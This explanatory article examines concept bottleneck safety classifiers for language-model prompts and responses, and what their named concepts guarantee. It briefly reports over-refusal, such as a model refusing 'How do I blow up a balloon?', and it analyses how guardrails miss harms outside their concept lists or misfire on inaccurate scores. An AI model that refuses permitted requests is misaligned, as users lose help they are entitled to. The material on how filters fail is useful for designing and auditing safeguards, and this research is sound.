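# Concept Bottleneck Models in Safety Classifiers and What Named Concepts Can Guarantee

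## What a concept bottleneck safety classifier is

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The text may be a user's prompt to a language model or the model's response. Developers use safety classifiers, often called "guardrails", as filters around a language model.

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier with two parts. The first part scores the input on a short list of properties with human-readable names, called concepts. The second part computes the answer from those scores alone. In a concept bottleneck safety classifier, the concepts might include "threatens a person" or "gives usable instructions", and the answer is a verdict of safe or unsafe.

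Named concepts are useful because filters make errors, both letting harmful text through and blocking harmless text. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting failures unsafe compliance and over-refusal. One of its examples is the question "How do I blow up a balloon?", which a language model may refuse because "blow up" sounds dangerous. A moderator who sees only the label "unsafe" on such a question has no stated reason to examine or correct. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) argue that auditors and domain experts need explanations too, since they may have to check that a prompt was blocked for a reason that the organisation's policy or the law recognises. They have reason to check, because classifiers can misapply a written policy. The benchmark *SafePyramid* (2026) tested this in 10 leading language models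 and 5 guard models that accept custom policies, and found all of them far from reliable, especially where one rule depends on another.

A reviewer who uses a classifier's stated reason to repair an error needs that reason to be what produced the verdict. If the classifier computes its verdict and explanation separately, the reviewer may repair the wrong thing. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026), which studies human-written comments, points out that a concept found by analysing a finished network can describe an input well even though the network's final layer never uses it. A bottleneck rules this out by computing the verdict from the concepts.

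### Definition and origin

In symbols, the model is

y = f(g(x)).

Here x is the text, the concept detector g turns x into a list of concept scores, and the decision head f turns that list into the verdict y. A hard score is either 0 or 1, while a soft score is a probability or some other real number.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and modern form. It requires the prediction to rely on the input "entirely through the bottleneck", and training to push each score towards a concept that people specified beforehand. The second requirement is necessary because almost any neural network has some layer that everything passes through, and nobody can read a reason for the prediction from several hundred unnamed numbers.

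Koh and colleagues present the idea as a revival of work from 2009, when Kumar and colleagues used intermediate attributes to recognise faces and Lampert and colleagues used them to recognise animals. Neural networks that predicted labels directly from pixels soon overtook these early versions, and the approach gained a reputation for giving up accuracy to gain readability.

Koh and colleagues tested that reputation on two image tasks. One was to grade knee arthritis in a set of 36,369 x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. The other was to identify the species in a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 on a grade that runs from 0 to 3, against 0.44 for a standard network. On the birds, they misclassified 19.9% to 24.3% of the test photographs, depending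 on the training scheme, against 17.5% for a standard network. The loss in accuracy therefore ranged from none to several percentage points. The x-ray task probably favours the method a little, since radiologists use those same clinical concepts to assign the grade. Harmful text has no agreed checklist of that kind.

*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two-part definition to human-written hate speech and counter speech, meaning replies that oppose hate speech. Its concepts are adjectives collected from the literature and refined with social scientists. A language model scores how well each adjective fits a post, and a small classifier uses the scores to label the post. The combined system averaged a macro-F1 of 0.69 across five datasets (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number between 0 and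 1) and beat the latest published results on four of them.

PL-Guard also fits the definition, and it works on language-model outputs. A language model judges whether each of a list of named statements, such as "the response refuses", is true of a prompt and its response. Explicit logical rules then combine the resulting probabilities into a risk score for each kind of violation. Chatterji and colleagues tested it on XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Without any guardrail, the underlying language model gave harmful help on 22.0% of the unsafe prompts. That fell to 6.0% with an ordinary language-model judge, which assesses the response directly, and to 0.5%, or one prompt, with PL-Guard. However, PL-Guard led to refusals on 14.4% of the safe prompts, compared with 5.2% for the judge. These percentages are rough, because they come from one benchmark and another language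 model did the scoring.

PL-Guard's rules use only the scores to make a recommendation. The final step then sends that recommendation and the user's request back to the language model to generate a new response, so the bottleneck applies to the recommendation but not to the text the user reads.

An earlier moderation system, *SafetyAnalyst* (2024), has the same two-part structure. It predicts safety solely from explicit features of possible harms and benefits, including who would be affected, how badly, and how likely that is. It adds these features up using a transparent formula with adjustable weights.

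### A running example

A toy classifier makes the definition concrete. It has three concepts, all with hard scores:

- W: a weapon is discussed.
- I: usable instructions are given.
- T: a person is threatened.

The decision head adds up a weighted sum and passes it through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a probability:

P(unsafe) = logistic(−4 + 1.5W + 3.5I + 5T).

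The weights are invented for illustration. Three hard scores give the decision head only eight possible inputs, so its entire behaviour fits in a small table.

| W | I | T | Weighted sum | P(unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.99 |
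| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.0 | 1.00 |

A text that only discusses a weapon gets 0.08, and one that also gives usable instructions gets 0.73. With a cut-off at 0.5, the table amounts to a short rule: a text is unsafe if it threatens a person, or if it discusses a weapon and gives instructions. PL-Guard has a rule similar to the second condition, which flags a case when the prompt concerns weapons and the response provides steps.

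Suppose a reviewer decides that the "instructions" in a text given a probability of 0.73 are only the cleaning advice in a museum leaflet. She sets I to 0, and the probability returns to 0.08. Replacing a concept score and recomputing the verdict is called an intervention. It also shows that this text would have passed without I.

That hypothetical is about the classifier. Koh and colleagues note that they intervene on the value of a concept inside the model, not on the concept in reality. In their example, if arthritis goes along with a swollen knee, a model can make good use of swelling as a concept, and correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the grade it predicts, even though inducing swelling in a patient would not give her arthritis. Similarly, setting I to 0 shows how the decision head treats a text with that pattern of scores, but it is not evidence that deleting a paragraph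 would make the text harmless.

The table also shows the one property that the architecture guarantees, which is that texts with equal concept scores get equal verdicts. If g(x) = g(x′) for two texts x and x′, then f(g(x)) = f(g(x′)), however else the texts differ. This follows from the form of the model, so it holds even for inputs that nobody has tested. If a scene from a thriller and a newspaper report both have the scores W = 1, I = 0, T = 0, both get 0.08. The writer's dialect can affect the verdict only by changing one of the scores. An auditor can learn the decision head's full behavior by reading the table's eight rows.

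### Other classifiers that come with reasons

Several kinds of safety classifier offer something that resembles a concept score, and none of them has this property as a matter of structure.

Some classifiers return a harm category. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) observe in *ConsisGuard* that guardrails such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard sort text directly into safety labels and give little evidence of how they reached them. A category narrows down the topic of the alleged harm, but it is already a judgement of harm. For example, the taxonomy that Wang and colleagues use has a category "Dangerous Weapons" under crimes and illegal activities, and a text belongs there only if it is harmful. The concept W, by contrast, applies to both a bomb recipe and a history of the crossbow. Even if a system calls a text unsafe exactly when some category score is high, so that the categories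 lie on the path, this doesn't explain why the score was high.

A second family of classifiers writes out its reasoning in prose before giving the verdict. The model still has access to the original text when it produces the label, so the rationale isn't a bottleneck even though it comes first. Wang and colleagues describe the final step as a function of the policy, the input and the rationale. The input is therefore a side channel, a route from the text to the verdict that bypasses the stated reasons. In a guardrail trained to write rationales, they found that sometimes the rationale named a harm but the verdict was "safe", and sometimes the rationale described a harmless request but the verdict was "unsafe". Their own training method made both kinds of mismatch rarer by training the two outputs to agree, but it didn't remove the side channel.

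*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a guardrail that reaches its verdict from compact internal representations and writes a readable explanation only on request. It runs 19.4 times as fast as the teacher model it was trained from, a guardrail that writes out its reasoning every time. Because the faster guardrail can reach a verdict without writing an explanation, the words a reviewer reads cannot have produced that verdict. Islam and colleagues report that the reconstructed explanations closely resemble the teacher's reasoning. This is good evidence that the explanations match the teacher's, but weaker evidence about why the faster guardrail blocked a particular prompt.

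A multi-task model may produce exactly the same named scores as a bottleneck, but its verdict does not depend on them. It has one shared network with two outputs, one for the verdict and one for the concepts or some other explanation. In Islam and Surdeanu's guardrail, for example, one output labels the prompt safe or unsafe, and the other marks the words that justify the label. Given a request to hack an account and steal personal data, the guardrail labels it unsafe and marks "hack", "steal" and "personal data". Koh and colleagues draw this arrangement as c ← x → y, where the input x feeds the concepts c and the verdict y separately. Changing a concept therefore leaves the verdict unchanged. Suppose a multi-task version of the running example reports I = 1 and a probability of 0.73. If the reviewer overwrites I with 0, the probability stays at 0.73.

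In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, the multi-task model was the most accurate of all, with 16.2% errors against 19.9% for the best bottleneck. Islam and Surdeanu also report a faithfulness evaluation that favours their multi-task explanations. But such an evaluation measures faithfulness only on test prompts, and it has to be repeated whenever the model or the traffic changes.

In an intermediate design, the decision head reads both the concept scores and the text. Overwriting the instructions score I then shifts the verdict, but by an unknown fraction of what it should, because the instructions may also affect the verdict directly through the text.

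Bottleneck models also differ from probes, which are small classifiers trained to recover a concept from the internal activity of a finished network. When Koh and colleagues probed their standard image networks, the probes got 9% of the bird concept labels wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Their deeper objection applies even to a perfect probe. Finding that a network's activity encodes "joint space is narrow" does not show whether the network's grade depends on it, and it is unclear how to edit that activity to change only this concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly write that probes generally give no causal evidence, although some variants are designed to, and that probes remain useful for auditing and early detection.

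### What the architecture leaves open

The structure y = f(g(x)) guarantees only that inputs with the same concept scores get the same verdict. It does not guarantee any of the four other conditions needed to take a verdict's named reasons at face value: the concepts must be complete, the detectors must be accurate, the scores must carry no extra information, and each detector must respond to the concept it is named after.

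**Complete concepts.** A set of concepts is complete to the extent that scoring every concept correctly is enough to determine the correct verdict. The concepts in the running example are far from complete. A response that reveals a private person's home address gets 0.02 because it discusses no weapon, gives no instructions and threatens nobody, and improving the three detectors would not help. The model of Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues has a milder form of the problem on real data. Performance rose by 1.8% on average when they gave the classifier ordinary text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) alongside the adjectives. The adjectives had evidently left something out, but adding the embeddings also ended the bottleneck, because embeddings are a side channel. Barez and colleagues consider incompleteness a particular weakness for safety work, where the worry is often about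 failures that nobody has thought of yet. A method that requires the concepts in advance is poorly placed to discover such failures.

**Accurate detectors.** The decision head treats whatever it receives as fact. If a text discusses a weapon and gives instructions, and the detector misses the instructions, the probability is 0.08 and the table has done its job perfectly on false information. Chatterji and colleagues document such a case in PL-Guard. The prompt asked how to get hold of another person's official record. PL-Guard gave the statement that the request was harmful a probability of only 0.060, and the statement that the response was harmful 0.107. From these the rules correctly derived a risk of 0.006, and the response went through. Chatterji and colleagues blame the scores and not the rules, and they suggest adding concepts for third-party records and for the user's authorisation.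 So the case is partly one of incompleteness as well. (They also concede that the benchmark's label is debatable, since the response pointed the user to the proper government office.)

A small change in one score can reverse a correct outcome. In the balloon case, PL-Guard gave 0.867 to "the response refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". The rule for over-refusal multiplies the two scores, giving about 0.54. PL-Guard recommends a helpful answer instead of a refusal when the product reaches 0.5. If the second score had been 0.57, the product would have been 0.49, and PL-Guard would have left the needless refusal in place. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities are uncalibrated, so a score of 0.6 may not mean that PL-Guard is right 60% of the time.

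**Scores free of extra information.** A soft score for W is a real number, so it can encode more than whether a weapon is present. If the detector gives 0.91 to one sort of weapon text and 0.94 to another, a flexible decision head can learn to treat them differently, based on a difference that no named concept describes. This is called leakage. The secured property still holds, but it is much less useful, because two texts rarely have exactly equal scores. Barez and colleagues note that some newer variants deliberately widen the bottleneck by giving each concept many numbers instead of one. These variants recover accuracy but let uninterpretable information into the bottleneck.

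A detector for instructions (I) might respond to numbered lists instead. If most instructions in the data come as numbered lists and little else does, its scores will agree with the labels and it will look accurate. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a skewed validation set can give high concept accuracy to a model that has learned a spurious correlation. A detector can therefore score well on the test data without detecting the concept it is named for.

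The problem is worse when concepts are named after training. Ranjbar and colleagues train concept scores without concept labels, then name them from the phrases that activate them most. They acknowledge that these names are descriptions for human inspection. In their main test, they switch off the concepts that most support a prediction and compare the effect with switching off random ones. This shows whether the decision head relies on a score, but not what the score means.

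Aswal and Hudelot (2025) give a clear example for prompts in *LLMSymGuard*. They extracted 8,192 features from the internal activity of a small language model, discarded those that rarely fired or fired mainly on boilerplate, and wrote logical blocking rules over the remaining 134. One feature they classed as boilerplate responded most strongly to the word "here" in an opening phrase shared by every prompt in their dataset. The 134 remaining features responded to meaningful content, but each fired strongly on several categories of harm. Their best rule caught 78.8% of the harmful test prompts and wrongly blocked 21.6% of the harmless ones. When the rule blocks a prompt, a reviewer can list exactly which features caused the block, but cannot give any of them a single accurate name.

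## Choosing the concepts

*LLMSymGuard* found its features before naming them, which is why no single name fits any of them. A developer who wants reliable names can write the list of concepts before training, but the list then limits the information about a text that the decision head can use.

### Sources of a harm vocabulary

Many developers already have a written policy, and the most direct method is to break it into true-or-false statements about a text. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) did this for language-model outputs at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They started from a content policy, which defines unsafe requests, and a behaviour policy, which sets out how a model should answer each kind of request. From these they wrote propositions about a response, for example that it apologises briefly, criticises the user's morals, or complies with at least part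 of the request. A language model estimates how likely each proposition is to be true, and the response's score is a weighted sum of 18 to 23 features built from these estimates.

Mu and colleagues kept the propositions narrow because, in their experience, language models answer narrow questions more accurately than they rate a response against a whole policy. The choice of grading model still matters a great deal. Averaged over the propositions, accuracy ran from 44% for the smallest model they tried to 94% for the largest. (They tuned the grading prompts on the same hand-labelled responses, so these figures are probably a little flattering.)

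A reviewer can trace each concept in such a list to a clause of the policy, but the list also has the policy's gaps. Mu and colleagues describe annotators who, when ranking answers to users asking about self-harm, preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. If the instructions don't mention the user's country, a vocabulary built from them won't have a concept for it.

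Some policies are taxonomies of risks. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes two, the risk taxonomy behind Llama Guard and the 14 harm categories of BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and language-model responses. Since each category presupposes harm, a taxonomy works better as a way to organize the vocabulary than as the vocabulary itself. For a category such as "weapons", somebody still has to write down what a text would contain.

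Domain experts can supply concepts that a general policy lacks. The US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year testing Claude models for nuclear risks, then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level it could share, so the list may omit some of what its experts know.

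Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of synthetic prompts. It raised no false alarms and caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the other 5.2% passed as benign. Overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real traffic. After deployment, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic doesn't describe a separate score for each indicator, so the case is evidence about where a vocabulary can come from but not about bottlenecks. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also used experts, refining their hate-speech adjectives with social scientists.

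A language model can also extract the vocabulary from examples. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4o to list every word and phrase relevant to the safety of each text in BeaverTails. They removed near-duplicates, grouped the remaining phrases into clusters, and had GPT-4o name each cluster, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This produced 483 concepts.

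Mining takes little effort, and it finds concepts that policy writers forgot. However, it can only find what the dataset contains and what the mining model labels as relevant. The 483 concepts include "pet care", "music genre" and "taste", which a safety expert would be unlikely to propose. Oesterling and colleagues themselves recommend that developers study edge cases and texts that annotators disagree about, then combine the language model's suggestions with their own.

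If a model also labels the concepts, they may be less accurate. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, found this on images with bottlenecks that relied on a vision-language model for concept labels. Expert labels on as little as 1% of the data improved the concepts. If the same holds for text, a developer with a small budget for expert time could have the experts label a sample of texts as well as review the list of concepts.

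### Factual and interpretive concepts

Concepts range from factual to interpretive, whatever their source. A reader can settle whether a text "mentions a weapon" by pointing to a word. Deciding whether it shows "malicious intent" requires judging why somebody wrote it. Many useful concepts lie in between, such as "gives usable instructions" from the running example, where readers may disagree about what counts as "usable".

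Factual concepts leave the moral judgement in the decision head. W alone does not distinguish a bomb recipe from a history of the crossbow, so the head needs further concepts and rules for combining them. The benefit is that anyone who disagrees with the judgement can find it in the head's weights.

Interpretive concepts move the judgement into the detector. The head can then be a simple rule, such as "unsafe if the intent is malicious", but the hard part of the decision happens inside a neural network that outputs only a score. At the extreme, a vocabulary whose only concept is "harmful" is complete but explains nothing. PL-Guard's statement that the request is harmful comes close to this. When that statement wrongly received a low score in the case of another person's official record, a reviewer could not tell why from the score.

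Intent is a more basic problem because the text may not reveal it. A toxicologist and a poisoner can type the same question, and a detector that reads only the question must give both the same intent score, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

A classifier could use only factual concepts and apply the policy to them as a rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Judging facts, judging norms*, using images of clothing, meals and dogs, and human-written forum comments. For each type of item, they invented a code that prohibited three features. One group of participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant reported any of the three. Another group read the code and judged directly whether an item broke it. Each group judged 2,000 items of each type, with 20 judgements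 per item.

In all four settings, labels from the group that only reported features showed more violations than the other group's direct judgments. Judging a violation therefore involves more than spotting the features. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and below 8 points for clothing and comments. It remained even when the group reporting features knew the setting, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. Classifiers trained on that group's labels also found more violations than human judges did.

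A safety classifier that mechanically applies a written rule to factual concept scores is therefore likely to block too much. The evidence is weaker for text than for images, since the two groups' judgements differed significantly on only 3.5% of individual comments. A developer can reduce the problem by fitting the decision head to verdicts people gave directly, so that the weights reflect how people apply the rule.

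Fitting the head this way doesn't settle how to label the concepts, because people's answers to a factual question can depend on why it is asked. In Balagopalan and colleagues' study, participants who were judging a violation were less likely to say that a feature was present, for 11 of the 12 features. The researchers had excluded features that depend on intent or specialist knowledge, so the difference arose even with concepts chosen to be easy.

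### The completeness limit

A list of concepts puts a floor under the classifier's error, and the floor can be calculated. Suppose the detectors are perfect, so that the decision head receives the true hard scores. Let c stand for one particular list of scores, such as W = 1, I = 1, T = 0. The head must give every text with this list the same verdict. If it chooses "unsafe", it is wrong about the share of those texts that are safe, P(safe | c). If it chooses "safe", it is wrong about the share that are unsafe, P(unsafe | c). The best it can do is choose the verdict with the smaller share of errors. Weighting each list by how often it occurs, P(c), and adding up gives

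lowest possible error = Σ P(c) × min[P(unsafe | c), P(safe | c)],

where the sum runs over all the lists c.

Take 1,000 invented texts, none of which threatens anybody, so that only W and I vary.

| Concepts present | Texts | Unsafe | Safe | Best verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W and I | 300 | 240 | 60 | unsafe | 60 |
| W only | 500 | 50 | 450 | safe | 50 |
| Neither | 200 | 4 | 196 | safe | 4 |
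| Total | 1,000 | 294 | 706 | | 114 |

No decision head can make fewer than 114 errors (11.4%) on these texts, so a larger neural network would do no better than the table. If a trained classifier has an error rate below 11.4% on the same texts, it must be using information that the named concepts don't carry.

The 114 errors consist of 60 harmless texts blocked and 54 harmful texts missed. A developer who cares more about the misses could also block every text that only discusses a weapon. That would reduce the misses to 4 but raise the number of harmless texts blocked to 510. Moving a cut-off trades one kind of error for the other, so the developer needs a better list of concepts to reduce both.

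Suppose a new concept records whether the instructions concern the care of museum pieces. It applies to 50 of the 300 texts with W and I, and 45 of those 50 are safe. The head can now pass these 50 texts, with 5 errors, and block the other 250, with 15. That group's errors fall from 60 to 20, and the total falls to 74, or 7.4%. A correctly scored extra concept can never raise the limit, because the head can ignore it, but it lowers the limit only if it separates texts that deserve different verdicts. *AnyBottle* (2026) similarly notes that coarse concepts are sufficient when the task depends on a coarse distinction. If the policy treats a hunting knife like any other weapon, splitting W into types of weapon does not lower the limit.

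The limit also depends on the mix of texts the classifier receives, so a vocabulary that is adequate for one product may be inadequate for another. If the three groups in the table made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the texts, with the same share of unsafe texts in each, the lowest possible error would be 17.6%.

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) turns the same idea into a completeness score. This is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores minus the accuracy of random guessing, divided by the same difference for the full model. Replacing the model's predictions with the correct labels measures completeness for a dataset instead of a model. The example's completeness score is then (0.886 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.77. That looks respectable partly because the baseline is low. Calling every text safe is already right 70.6%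 of the time, and using that as the baseline reduces the score to 0.61.

Yeh and colleagues also show why it is risky to judge concepts one at a time. In their example, each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, and the answer is "yes" when an odd number of concepts are present. Removing any one concept makes the rest useless for predicting the answer, so accuracy drops to 50% and completeness to zero. Harm rarely depends on concepts in this way, but it is plausible that, in milder cases, a concept looks useless until the list includes the one it interacts with.

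*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) uses a toy task with three concepts, each recording whether a number is positive. The answer is "yes" if at least two of the numbers are positive. If each number is positive half the time, independently of the others, a head that knows only two of the concepts has an error rate of at least 25%, because the missing concept decides the answer whenever the two known ones differ. Designers can add unnamed scores to the bottleneck in the hope that training will make them represent the missing concept, but the paper's experiments with incomplete concept lists cast doubt on whether the resulting model is still interpretable.

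The limit generalizes to scores and outputs of any kind. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) define a "model completeness error" as the lowest error any head could reach when predicting an existing model's output from the concepts. They also prove a bound showing that this error is small if a decoder can closely reconstruct the model's internal representation from the concepts and the model's output changes smoothly with that representation. This completeness is relative to the model, so concepts that perfectly reproduce a mistaken model are complete but still yield wrong verdicts.

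Counting cannot fill in the table for a long vocabulary. With 483 hard concepts there are 2⁴⁸³ possible lists of scores, so almost every text may have its own list, and applying the formula directly to the sample would give an error near zero. A practical alternative is to train a flexible head on the true concept labels and measure its error on new texts. This estimate tends to be above the real limit, because the trained head may not be the best possible one.

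Some of the remaining error may come from annotator disagreement rather than missing concepts. When two annotators disagree about a text, its label depends on who read it, and no description of the text can predict that.

### Annotator Policy Models

To measure how often such disagreements occur, Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label responses in the part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons. Each pair of models disagreed on roughly 10–20% of the texts. The researchers attribute disagreement among annotators to misunderstood instructions, ambiguous policies, and real differences in values. Clearer instructions and policies solve the first two problems, but people with different values will still disagree even when they all understand the policy.

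Asking annotators to explain their decisions is expensive, and both people and language models often misreport how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues therefore infer each annotator's reasons by fitting a concept bottleneck model, called an Annotator Policy Model, to that annotator's labels. All the models share the same 483 concepts and the same detector, which compares a numerical summary of the text with one of each concept and marks about 10 concepts as present in an average text. Only the decision head differs between annotators. It is either a weighted sum without negative weights or a rule made of ORs and ANDs.

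The shared detector is meant to isolate differences in judgement. If the concepts record only facts, two annotators whose models have different heads must be weighing the same facts differently. Oesterling and colleagues describe their concepts as free of interpretation, but the published list includes "intent", "harm", "ethical violations", "poor judgment" and "unacceptability". Detecting concepts like these already involves some of the judgement, and that part is the same in every annotator's model.

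On BeaverTails, the models trained on the dataset's own human labels matched those labels on up to 91% of new texts. Those trained to imitate one of the five language models matched its labels on 71–83% of new texts, reaching 80% for only three of the five. That is still a good result for a short list of weights or rules imitating a model with billions of parameters.

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the same 483 concepts to WildGuardMix, another dataset of prompts and language-model responses, and fitted new heads. Accuracy was 74–80%, which they describe as minimal degradation. That is fair for the language-model annotators, since some figures fell and others rose, but for the datasets' own labels accuracy dropped from about 90% to 76%. More worrying for a safety classifier, the OR-of-ANDs rules caught only 48–62% of the WildGuardMix texts that the annotator had labeled unsafe. These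 errors can come from missing concepts, a crude detector or too simple a head, and the experiment doesn't separate the three.

The most heavily weighted concepts also differed between the datasets. In the model of GPT-4o on BeaverTails, they were "weaponry" and "substances", which are close to factual. On WildGuardMix, which covers more kinds of harm, they were "offensive content" and "manipulation". A reviewer can't learn from the weight on "offensive content" what GPT-4o treats as offensive.

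To test whether the method recovers a known difference, Oesterling and colleagues created two synthetic annotators. "Alice" is GPT-4o told to treat weapons as safe, and "Bob" is GPT-4o told to treat drugs as safe. Alice's fitted model did not rely on weapon concepts, and Bob's did not rely on drug concepts. Among the concepts that only one of the two models used, Alice's were all about drugs and Bob's were all about weapons. This was an easy test because the annotators differed on topics that have their own concepts in the vocabulary. It does not establish whether the method would detect a subtler disagreement, such as one about how much detail makes instructions dangerous.

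Oesterling and colleagues also tested their fitted models on edited texts. For each text that both an annotator and the fitted model had called unsafe, they identified the concepts that led to the model's verdict. They gave GPT-4o these concepts and the model's weights or rules, and asked it to change the text as little as possible while flipping the model's prediction. The annotator's verdict also flipped for a large proportion of the texts, and the model and the annotator agreed on a majority of the edited versions. The researchers conclude that their models capture the features that cause annotators' decisions, "not just correlates".

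Editing the text is the right kind of test for such a claim because it changes what the annotator reads, not just a score inside the model. But the edits don't isolate the named concepts. One published example changes a passage about shipping a bomb into one about shipping a gift, which would be safe under almost any theory of why the original was unsafe.

In another, the instructions for making a petrol bomb stay the same, and GPT-4o merely adds a note that the description is fictional and that nobody should attempt it. The annotator, also GPT-4o, changed its verdict to safe. The weapon and the instructions are still there, so removing them cannot explain the change. The disclaimer explains it better, and a head without negative weights cannot represent a disclaimer as a reason for safety. (The fitted model's own prediction might still flip, since the detector compares the whole text with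 each concept, and an added sentence can push a concept below the threshold while its subject matter remains.)

Oesterling and colleagues also report no control, such as edits made without the model's guidance or edits that remove concepts irrelevant to its prediction. GPT-4o may be able to make a text look safe without that guidance, particularly when GPT-4o also judges the result. Without a control like Ranjbar and colleagues' random concepts, the edits support only the claim that the fitted models often predict how an annotator will respond to a changed text. They don't establish that the named concepts cause that response.

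In the DICES dataset, 123 people rated each of 350 conversations between a chatbot and users who were trying to provoke it. The raters were asked to judge only the chatbot's responses. Oesterling and colleagues wrote a new list of 54 concepts for this dataset because the concepts had to distinguish what the user said from what the chatbot said. Some describe the user, such as "user: seeking validation or permission", and others describe the chatbot, such as "model: changing the subject".

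They compared each rater's model with one fitted to labels from safety experts, and found three patterns:

- Some raters called a conversation unsafe when the user said something harmful, even though the chatbot had responded safely. They had misread the instructions and judged the whole conversation.
- Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The policy did not settle whether deflection was good enough.
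- Others objected to follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which the policy did not clearly cover either.

The experts labeled the examples of all three patterns "safe". A majority vote would have treated every dissent as noise, although the first pattern calls for better instructions and the other two call for a decision about the policy. This is a good reason to use named concepts even in a project that never deploys a bottleneck as a filter.

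The findings about groups are more tentative. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot later talked kindly about the wonders of nature before asking about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, raters with a college degree objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, while those with less education did not. Oesterling and colleagues take the texts that only one group calls unsafe and measure how many are covered by rules found only in that group's model. A rule can score well on this measure even if it also fires on texts where the groups agree. With only 350 conversations, some of the rules may describe just one or two cases. Oesterling and colleagues claim no causal link between demographic identity and views on safety.

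They also suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's model, so that the combined model flags what any group considers harmful. Each rule in these models can only make a text more likely to be classified as unsafe, so the combination would protect minorities from harms that the majority overlooks but would also block more text that most people accept. People still have to decide how to weigh that protection against the extra blocking.

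### Harms missing from the list

Policies, experts and mined examples all describe harms that people have already encountered, which is why Barez and colleagues suggest that methods that discover features may suit safety work better than a list of concepts written in advance.

Most existing guardrails also use a fixed list, sorting text into predefined risk categories (*YuFeng-XGuard*, 2026). But a fixed list limits a bottleneck more than an ordinary classifier, which reads the whole text and may react to a new harm because it resembles an old one in some way that nobody has named. A bottleneck cannot tell a new harm from a harmless text if both produce the same concept scores. Annotator Policy Models add to the problem by predicting "safe" unless some concept provides evidence of harm, so a harm outside the vocabulary passes by default.

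The list of concepts need not stay fixed. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends calculating a completeness score and labelling further concepts if it is too low. Chatterji and colleagues similarly suggest adding concepts to PL-Guard. In the running example, a concept for revealing a private address would let the classifier catch the response that currently gets 0.02. The developer would have to label existing texts for the new concept and refit the head, which takes little work if a language model does the labelling.

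This procedure works for harms that appear in the labelled data. A harm that never appears there adds nothing to the measured error, so a vocabulary can look complete while the classifier passes every text containing that harm. Someone has to notice the harm before the procedure can address it, for instance by reading a random sample of the texts the classifier let through.

Automatic discovery can find some of the concepts missing from a list. *AnyBottle* trains a bottleneck to imitate a teacher model, and keeps adding concepts discovered in a network's internal features until they account for the remaining disagreement with the teacher. If the teacher detects a harm that the current list misses, the two models' outputs will differ, which can lead the procedure to add a concept. A harm that the teacher also misses produces no such disagreement, so no concept is added for it. *AnyBottle*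 acknowledges a related risk, that the bottleneck will copy a shortcut the teacher relies on. The discovered concepts are also named only after training, so a developer must check the names before relying on them.

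## Detecting each concept in a text

Once the list of concepts is fixed, each text needs a score for every concept on the list. A developer needs labels for a sample of texts to train or test the detectors, and then scores for every text the finished classifier processes. Labeling a sample of 10,000 texts for 50 concepts requires 500,000 labels.

Very few real-world datasets include concept labels, as Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters*. They instead generate synthetic datasets, in which a researcher can set the quality of the annotation and see how it affects a bottleneck model. A developer with real prompts and responses has to obtain the labels by paying people, prompting a language model or comparing embeddings.

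### Human labels

Human annotators are the most expensive source of concept labels. *Language in a Bottle* (2022), which builds bottlenecks for images, used 477 annotators to collect three judgements on each concept, at an average of $14.50 an hour and a total cost of $2,100. The annotators checked the quality of the concepts but did not label every concept in every image. Having three people judge each of the 500,000 pairs of text and concept above would cost about $60,000, at ten seconds a judgement and the same hourly rate.

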